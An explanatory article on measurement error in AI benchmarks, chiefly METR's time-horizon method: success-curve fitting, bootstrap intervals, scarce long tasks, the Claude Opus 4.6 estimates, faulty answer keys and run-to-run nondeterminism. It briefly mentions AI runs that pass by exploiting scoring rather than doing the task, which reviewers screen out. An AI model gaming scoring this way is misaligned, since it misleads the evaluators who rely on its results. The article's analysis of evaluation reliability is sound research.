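# Measurement error in AI benchmark scores and human task times

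## How benchmark results become a forecast date, and where error enters

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and over time. Because scores have risen fairly steadily, forecasters also use them to date future events. They plot the results against time, fit a trend, and read off the milestone date, when the trend will reach a level they care about, such as the ability to do a month of a programmer's work. Every number behind that date comes from a measurement that contains error. Test sets are small, a model that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, the software around a model affects its score, and some people take several times as long as others to do the same job. Some of these errors can move a milestone date by years, while others barely change it.

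The most closely studied case comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. The researchers fit a success curve for each model, then fit a trend across models from 2019 to 2025. By extending that trend, they forecast that AI will handle tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) some time between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

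### From timed people to a success curve

That study used a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

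METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. A timed human attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. A one-hour attempt and a four-hour attempt therefore give two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 tasks that had no baseline, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

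The AI model then attempts the same tasks. A language model only produces text, so researchers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. Kwa and colleagues gave each model about eight attempts, or runs, at each task and counted each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems rated at eight hours each, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Each task becomes a point on a chart, with its length on the horizontal axis and the share of runs the model passed on the vertical axis.

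Through these points the researchers draw a curve of fixed shape:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task length, p is the probability that the model completes the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, large negative numbers give probabilities near 0, and zero gives one half. The two unknowns, h and β, differ from model to model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

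It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Take an imaginary model with a time horizon of two hours, and compare a steep curve with a shallow one:

| Task length | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

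Both curves have the same 50% horizon, but they describe quite different systems, since one is dependable on half-hour tasks and the other is not. For this reason METR also reports an 80% time horizon. Success four times out of five means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is the t that solves (h/t)^β = 4:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The formula assumes natural logarithms. In the table it gives 30 minutes for the steep curve and 7.5 minutes for the shallow one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

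For each model, the fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Tasks come in families of similar problems whose results tend to rise and fall together, so the procedure weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as four tasks.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed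 results on the rest.

Human time is plotted on a log scale because the tasks vary so widely in length. On an ordinary scale running to 30 hours, all the tasks under ten minutes would be bunched together at the left edge. Equal distances on a log scale represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from five hours to ten. The data also give the choice some support, since average success across models falls in close to a straight line against the log of human time, with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of about 0.8.

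Time-horizon estimates assume that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced that straight line with a flexible curve and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A line of models improving at a constant pace would then seem to speed up as it crossed the flat range. METR also tried other shapes for the success curve in a March 2026 note. Reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons.

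### From time horizons to a date

In the second stage, Kwa and colleagues plotted the log of each model's time horizon against the date its developer announced it, and fitted a straight line by least squares. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, so the frontier time horizon doubles over a constant period, called the doubling time.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Going by these two models alone, the horizon doubled between 11 and 12 times in a little over six years, or about once every 190 days. The line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days.

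Extending the line to a threshold takes one more formula:

milestone date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting horizon)

A forecast can start from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times as long, or about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that growth takes 3.7 years, which puts the milestone in December 2028. The fitted line reaches the threshold later because o3 lies above it.

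Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024, and the same calculation then gives November 2027. The thirteen-month gap between those dates comes mostly from the choice of which period to extrapolate, and measuring each model more accurately would not settle that choice. Measurement error adds further uncertainty to both dates.

### Random error, systematic error and confidence intervals

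Random error, such as when one baseliner is tired and another is quick, falls in either direction and averages out as measurements accumulate. Systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, so taking more measurements doesn't reduce it. For example, if all the baseliners lack the background that a project's own engineers have, their times will be too long however many of them METR hires. METR thinks this is the case, and that its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need.

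The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, or how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole measurement. If a model passes half of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of its 50% score is 5 percentage points. With 25 tasks it is 10 points, because a quarter of the data doubles the error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 40% to 60% with 100 tasks and from 30% to 70% with 25. If a researcher repeated the measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

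Time horizons have no simple formula for their uncertainty, so METR estimates it with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to imitate repeating the experiment. A computer draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits everything to the resampled data, and it does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

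Intervals for single models are much wider. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 gives about 5 hours for that month. The estimate therefore looks like a sharp acceleration, but the bottom of its interval is roughly on the old trend. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different task suites.

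A confidence interval reflects only the errors that its procedure simulates. METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs, but it treats human times as exact and does not account for systematic error. For example, METR's confidence intervals did not reflect a mistake that it corrected in March 2026. A penalty term in its fitting code had made all the success curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

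The same mistake had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and an error of that kind makes the trend look steeper than it is. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. It still moves the milestone date by one doubling time for each factor of two.

### Where the error comes in

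Error enters the first stage in four places. One is the choice of tasks. Any suite is a sample of the tasks its builders might have written, and tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions for a single model. Much of this error is common to all the models because they all face the same tasks. A suite whose two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI will overstate every model's horizon. The error then acts much like a shift in the level of the trend, so Kwa and colleagues place more confidence in the trend's slope than in any one model's horizon.

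Another is variation between runs, which comes from the chance element in how a model generates its output. More runs reduce it.

Error also enters through the scaffold and the scoring rule, which are chosen rather than sampled. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small separate set of tasks, and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. Software and staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and several reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. A different but defensible decision at any of these steps would give a different horizon, and more runs under the same decisions would not reveal that difference.

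The last place error enters is the human task time. Baseliners' times on the same task often differ severalfold, and some tasks have only a researcher's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to METR's analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.

On the chart of success against task length, the choice of tasks, random variation between runs, and decisions about scaffold and scoring all change the height of the points, while errors in the human time move them sideways. Random errors in height scatter the points above and below the curve, but with enough tasks the fitted curve still comes out about right. Random errors in length flatten the curve, an effect statisticians call attenuation, and adding more tasks with equally poor time estimates does not correct it.

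### METR's measurements at the end of 2026

The figures in general use come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January. Its suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The method stayed the same, though METR now launches six runs per task. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks help constrain the upper end of the success curve. They are also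 expensive to time, and if their lengths rest more on estimates than on baselines, some of the error will have moved from the curve's vertical axis, success rate, to its horizontal axis, task length.

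## Too few long tasks: Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite

The choice of tasks is the largest source of error in METR's time horizons. For an ordinary benchmark score, a short formula gives the size of this error. If a model passes a share p of T independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/T)

| Number of tasks | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | Standard error at a 90% pass rate |
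|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

On a 200-task benchmark, the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 43% to 57%. If researchers test two models on different sets of 200 tasks, a five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Researchers usually give all the models the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. For two models with similar scores, a correlation that high cuts the standard error of the difference roughly in half, because a chance selection of easy tasks raises both scores and most of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

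A time horizon depends heavily on the tasks of about that length, and there are few of those for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite take people eight hours or more. If a model passes half of 31 independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 9 percentage points. Near the model's 50% mark, the success curve falls by about β/4 for each unit of the natural log of task length, so an error of Δp in the pass rate moves the log of the horizon by about 4Δp/β. A 9-point error therefore changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4 if β is 1, and by a factor of 1.8 if β is 0.6, which gives a flatter curve.

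### Task families and the bootstrap

Those figures assume that the tasks are independent, but METR's tasks come in about 80 families of between 1 and 20 tasks each. A model that can solve one member of a family can probably solve others. If the results within a family of m tasks have a correlation of r, the family gives as much information about the average pass rate as

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tasks. With no correlation, 16 tasks count as 16. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as four, and with a perfect correlation they count as one. METR's weighting, which gives a family of 16 the influence of four tasks, is therefore about right if the correlation in such a family is 0.2. The exact weights matter little for the horizons themselves. METR found that dropping them changes the estimates by less than 10%.

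Families matter more for the width of the confidence interval, so METR's bootstrap has three levels. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families in the current suite, so the computer builds each artificial suite by drawing 79 families at random, with repeats allowed. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the artificial suites, appears once in another 37%, and appears two or more times in the rest. Within each drawn family, the computer draws as many tasks as the family contains, again with repeats. It then does the same with each task's runs, so a task that a model passed on four of six runs might come out as six of six or two of six. It recalculates the family weights before fitting each new curve.

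Drawing families before tasks makes the interval wider and a better measure of the uncertainty. If the computer drew tasks straight from the pool of 228, a family of 16 would supply roughly 16 tasks to almost every artificial suite, and the interval would not reflect how much the result depended on METR having built that family. When the computer draws families first, all 16 tasks can be left out together or appear twice.

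METR describes the resulting interval as the spread to expect from an entirely new set of tasks. This assumes that the existing task families are a random sample from a larger population, which they are not. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that its staff mostly write tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within a year or two. They try to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but choosing tasks this way could still bias the whole suite, and resampling would not reveal the bias.

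METR's move from the old suite to the new one in January 2026 gives a partial test of the intervals. The organisation removed 15 tasks, added 73 and estimated 14 models again. It attributes the changes in their horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
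| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The estimate for the 1106 version of GPT-4 fell just below its old interval, which started at 4.0 minutes. This is a lenient test because the suites share 155 tasks, and two fully separate suites would probably disagree more. Estimates also fell for the old models and rose for the new ones. Kwa and colleagues had trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon because an easy suite raises every model's estimate, but here the change of tasks altered the slope as well as the level.

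### Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

The long tasks added in the new suite at first narrowed the intervals. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The intervals widened again with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimates the new model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.3 times the bottom of the interval, and the top is 5.5 times the estimate.

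The interval is lopsided because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that are too long for the model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. If an artificial suite leaves out several of the long tasks the model failed, the fitted curve can cross 50% at a much longer task length. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

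Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, but also wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Joel Becker, another METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His starting figure is higher than 12 hours, apparently because it dates from before METR corrected its fitting code in March.

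METR also tested how much the estimate depends on public tasks. Most of the suite is private, but statements and solutions for 34 tasks are public, along with a request not to train models on them. These include 28 of the 157 tasks from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, and all five of the RE-Bench machine-learning problems. When METR dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

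To find the cause, METR listed the public tasks on which Opus 4.5 had failed at least one run, and compared the two models:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: which_does_worse | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic_regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: nanogpt_chat_rl | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: rust_codecontests_inference | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small_scaling_law | 25% | 86% |
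| RE-Bench: fix_embedding | 50% | 100% |

Four of the five RE-Bench problems account for nearly all the improvement. Opus 4.5 had already passed the fifth on every run. METR rates all five at eight hours. The suite has few tasks around that length, and those tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

Training on the public problems could explain the gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done this, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the problems. METR also noted that RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, which involve making a program or model perform better, and that Opus 4.6 does well on such problems elsewhere. METR sees the gap as an example of how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

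If METR is right, the high scores are real, but it is still unclear what horizon to give Opus 4.6. The model would have a longer horizon on optimisation problems than on other work, so the overall figure would depend on how many optimisation problems the suite included. Neither 12 hours nor 7 would then be the correct answer, though both lie inside the published interval.

The interval may also be too narrow. Going by METR's task labels, each RE-Bench problem is its own family, so the bootstrap draws the five independently. If a single skill produced all five results, the evidence is weaker than the calculation assumes.

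### How one-minute tasks change a twelve-hour horizon

Each model's success curve has a single slope, β, which has to serve for tasks of one second and tasks of 30 hours. The performance of a strong model on very easy tasks can therefore change its estimated horizon. Take an imaginary model that passes 80% of two-hour tasks. The table gives three curves that all agree on that figure:

| Slope β | Predicted failures on one-minute tasks | 50% time horizon |
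|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 481 | 8 hours |
| 0.8 | 1 in 185 | 11.3 hours |
| 0.6 | 1 in 72 | 20.2 hours |

If the suite has few long tasks, whether the model's estimated time horizon is 8 or 20 hours depends largely on whether it fails one in 480 easy attempts or one in 70. Those failures may be poor evidence of how well it handles tasks that take a person a day.

The fitting procedure makes the problem worse because it heavily penalizes unexpected failures on easy tasks. The penalty for each result is minus the natural log of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.7, while a failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, about ten times as much. Language models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the procedure can reduce the resulting penalties by flattening the whole curve. METR notes that a pass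 rate of 90% on tasks where the curve predicted 99.9% is enough to distort the fit substantially. The flatter curve gives a strong model a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon.

METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and refitting the curve. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Under the formula for the 80% horizon, these figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. No other model's 50% horizon fell much in this test, probably because the others fail enough of the longer tasks to constrain the right-hand side of the curve.

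An estimate that falls when a model does better is a poor guide to how good the model is. One remedy is to fit a single slope for all the models, so that a few mistakes by one model cannot flatten its curve. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of them. METR's figures imply that the shared slope would put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. The method assumes that success falls off with task length equally fast for every model, and METR has too little data on long tasks to check this for frontier models.

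The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also concerned the slope. Until then the fitting code had maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood is the measure of how well the curve fits the results, and the second term is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and they use it to stop estimates from running to extremes when data are scarce. Here METR had no good reason to pull every slope towards zero. The organisation has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

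The penalty flattened each model's curve, tilting it around the middle of the data. A weak model's curve crosses 50% at a task length below the middle, so the tilt shortened its 50% horizon. A strong model's curve crosses above the middle, so the tilt lengthened its horizon. The 50% horizons of models in between barely changed. Those of recent models changed most because they lie well above the middle, where there were few long tasks to constrain the curve. If Becker's fourteen and a half hours was the old estimate for Opus 4.6, the correction lowered it by about 17%. The penalty had also shortened the 80% horizons of all models, and correcting it changed those of earlier models more.

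### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Critics had pointed out the shortage of long tasks before Opus 4.6 appeared. Through most of 2025, the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in that range. With 14 independent tasks, the standard error of a 50% pass rate is 13 percentage points. The critics added that one or two extra successes would visibly change a model's measured horizon. Because descriptions of the HCAST tasks were public, they said, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

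In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa accepted much of this. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. He defended the study by saying it had set out to estimate the long-run trend, in which horizons range over several orders of magnitude. It hardly matters for that trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

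The arithmetic supports him over the long run. The horizon doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 and o3. If the figure for o3 were wrong by a factor of two, the count would be off by one doubling, or about 9%. The same error matters much more over a short period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came out in the same year, with horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on the new suite. That is 2.4 doublings, so an error of one doubling would change the measured pace by about 40%.

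METR's change of suite had a similar effect. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The critics' point therefore applies most strongly to claims that progress sped up or slowed down within a particular year, which also affect near-term forecasts most.

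Kwa conceded that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The obvious solution is to add more long tasks, but they are hard to get. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Nguyen and Fithian say each task usually gets about four attempts, which would bring the cost to at least $32,000 per task. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

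### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

A larger suite reduces sampling error but doesn't fix faulty tasks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, is a well-known example. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and two years later GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

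Suppose a share f of the questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model never gives those wrong answers. A model that knows a share a of the material then scores a × (1 − f). With f at 6.5%, a model that knows 90% scores 84%, and one that knows everything scores 93.5%. Adding more questions with the same error rate would narrow the confidence interval around each score but leave the scores too low. A trend fitted to the scores would level off at about 93.5% because of the errors in the test, and someone might mistake this for a limit of the models.

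METR's own tasks have had faults too. When it built the new suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, sometimes revising the human time as well. METR says it generally did so because of confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring code, or scoring that a model could satisfy without doing the task. Confusing descriptions make capable models fail, while exploitable scoring lets models pass without the skill the task is meant to test. These faults bias scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, particularly among tasks of a given length.

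In a time-horizon estimate, the effect of a broken task also depends on its length. A faulty long task that nobody can pass lowers a strong model's horizon, but a faulty one-minute task can raise it, because the fitting procedure treats the failures as the model's own errors on easy work and flattens the curve. To allow for this, METR tried capping the predicted pass rate at 99.5%, even for the easiest tasks. The cap lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only slightly, to about 11 hours, so faults at a rate of one in 200 would explain little of the uncertainty.

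Much smaller error rates matter when an AI system must be highly reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each range of lengths. By the formula for the standard error, a 99% pass rate measured on 300 independent tasks would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. For that measurement to work, far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% time horizon of zero for every model.

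## The same model run again: variation between repeated attempts

Fixing faulty tasks and writing new ones still leaves the variation between runs, even when the instructions and the scaffold stay the same.

### Why a second attempt can end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at zero it always picks the most likely token, so the model should write the same text every time.

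Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

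The differences between runs start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up long sums. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

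The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the fix, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, now offers a version of the fix. An evaluator who uses a model through its developer's servers has to accept whatever setup the developer runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the answers, especially for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

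Small differences in wording between runs can grow when a model works as an agent, because it takes many steps and reads its own earlier output before each one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a smaller model, at temperature zero, had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The outputs matched for 93 tokens, then worded the next sentence differently. One run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

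Scores also depend on the computer on which the agent works. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do through a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks failed because of faults in the test environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

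Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limits. Environment failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limits. The model's score barely changed between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 points between there and no limits, for a total gain of 6 points.

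At that point, the extra memory was letting the agent use methods that the tighter limits ruled out. On one statistical task, some models first install a large collection of data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. The memory limit can therefore change which model looks better.

A fixed memory limit causes a systematic error, which recurs whenever the benchmark is rerun under the same limit. Intermittent faults, such as a slow connection at a busy hour, are closer to random error. Anthropic saw pass rates vary with the time of day, though it did not measure the effect formally. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method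 to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

### How far scores move between reruns

Most published agent scores come from one run per task. To see how much such a score depends on luck, Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these software problems, on which automated tests decide whether a fix works. They combined three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with two scaffolds, tried each pair at two temperatures, and ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the twelve set-ups. That made 60,000 attempts. This table gives half of the set-ups, with the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of one run's score from the average:

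| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points |

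Across all twelve set-ups, the standard deviation of each set-up's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points.

The top places on coding leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Suppose two models are equally good and each one's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this experiment. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. By chance alone, one will lead by two points or more about a third of the time, and by three or more about one time in six. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless both models were tested under the same documented conditions.

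The number of complete runs each model needs for a reliable comparison is

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

Detecting a true difference of Δ between two models takes about n = 2(2.8σ/Δ)² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 2.8 comes from the usual conventions of a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With the same σ, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, so a developer who published only that run would turn a random error into a systematic one.

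Larger gaps between models persist across reruns, though their size varies. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, includes three rounds for each of eight agents. Hy4-Preview came first every time, with scores of 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second with 27.9%, 29.3% and 32.1%. The lead varied from about 3 to 8 points. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose averages were less than a point apart, traded third and fourth place. The size of the lead matters more than the order to forecasters, who fit trends to the scores.

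A benchmark score averages luck over hundreds of tasks, but on a single task the variation between runs can exceed the differences between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) paired three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The scores from a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

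### What more runs can and cannot reduce

A benchmark score has two sources of random error, the luck of which tasks are in the test and the luck of each attempt. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, as

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here n is the number of tasks and T is the number of runs per task. The between-task variance σ_b² is large if some tasks are much easier for the model than others, and the within-task variance σ_w² is large if its results on the same task vary a lot between runs. Raising n shrinks both terms, but raising T shrinks only the within-task term, so even an unlimited number of runs leaves a variance of σ_b²/n.

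For pass-or-fail tasks, the between-task and run-to-run variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. The between-task share of this total is also the correlation between two runs of the same task, called the intraclass correlation. A model that scores 50% has a correlation of 1 if it always passes the same half of the tasks, and 0 if it has an even chance on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for getting the same result each time a task is repeated.

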